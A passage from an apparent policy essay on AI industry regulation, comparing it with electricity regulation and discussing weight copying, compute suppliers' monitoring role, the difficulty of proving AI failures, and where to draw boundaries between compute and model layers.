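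Models can also be copied. Unlike a reactor, which a regulator can shut, a model can't be fully recalled once someone publishes or steals its weights, the numbers that make it work. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese models with published weights accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. This figure covers one platform at one time, but it shows how much use could escape an American rule about who owns a developer. Because a large model still needs computers to run on, compute suppliers may be the only companies able to stop a dangerous copy, which makes a duty to monitor more important than the electricity record would suggest.

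Penalties and liability work only when someone can find and prove a failure, which is also harder with AI models than with electricity. Customers know when the power goes out, although companies may still dispute the cause, as they did in Spain. People may disagree about whether an AI model failed at all, and some failures may never be discovered. California alleges that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open about them.

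Finally, AI changes too fast to study the way economists studied electricity. Hausman's and Cicala's comparisons needed a decade or more of data from plants and wires that barely changed. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat the largest American companies' models with a fraction of their resources. OpenAI's estimate of its compute bill rose from about $600 billion to $856 billion between February and July 2026.

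Narechania and Sitaraman accept that products change quickly but argue that the layers are stable enough to regulate. The concentration of the cloud market supports their argument. The boundary between the layers is less settled. Anthropic began signing leases for its own data-center program only around the end of September 2026. A separation law would have to specify whether a developer that leases chips in a partner's building is a customer of the compute layer or part of it.
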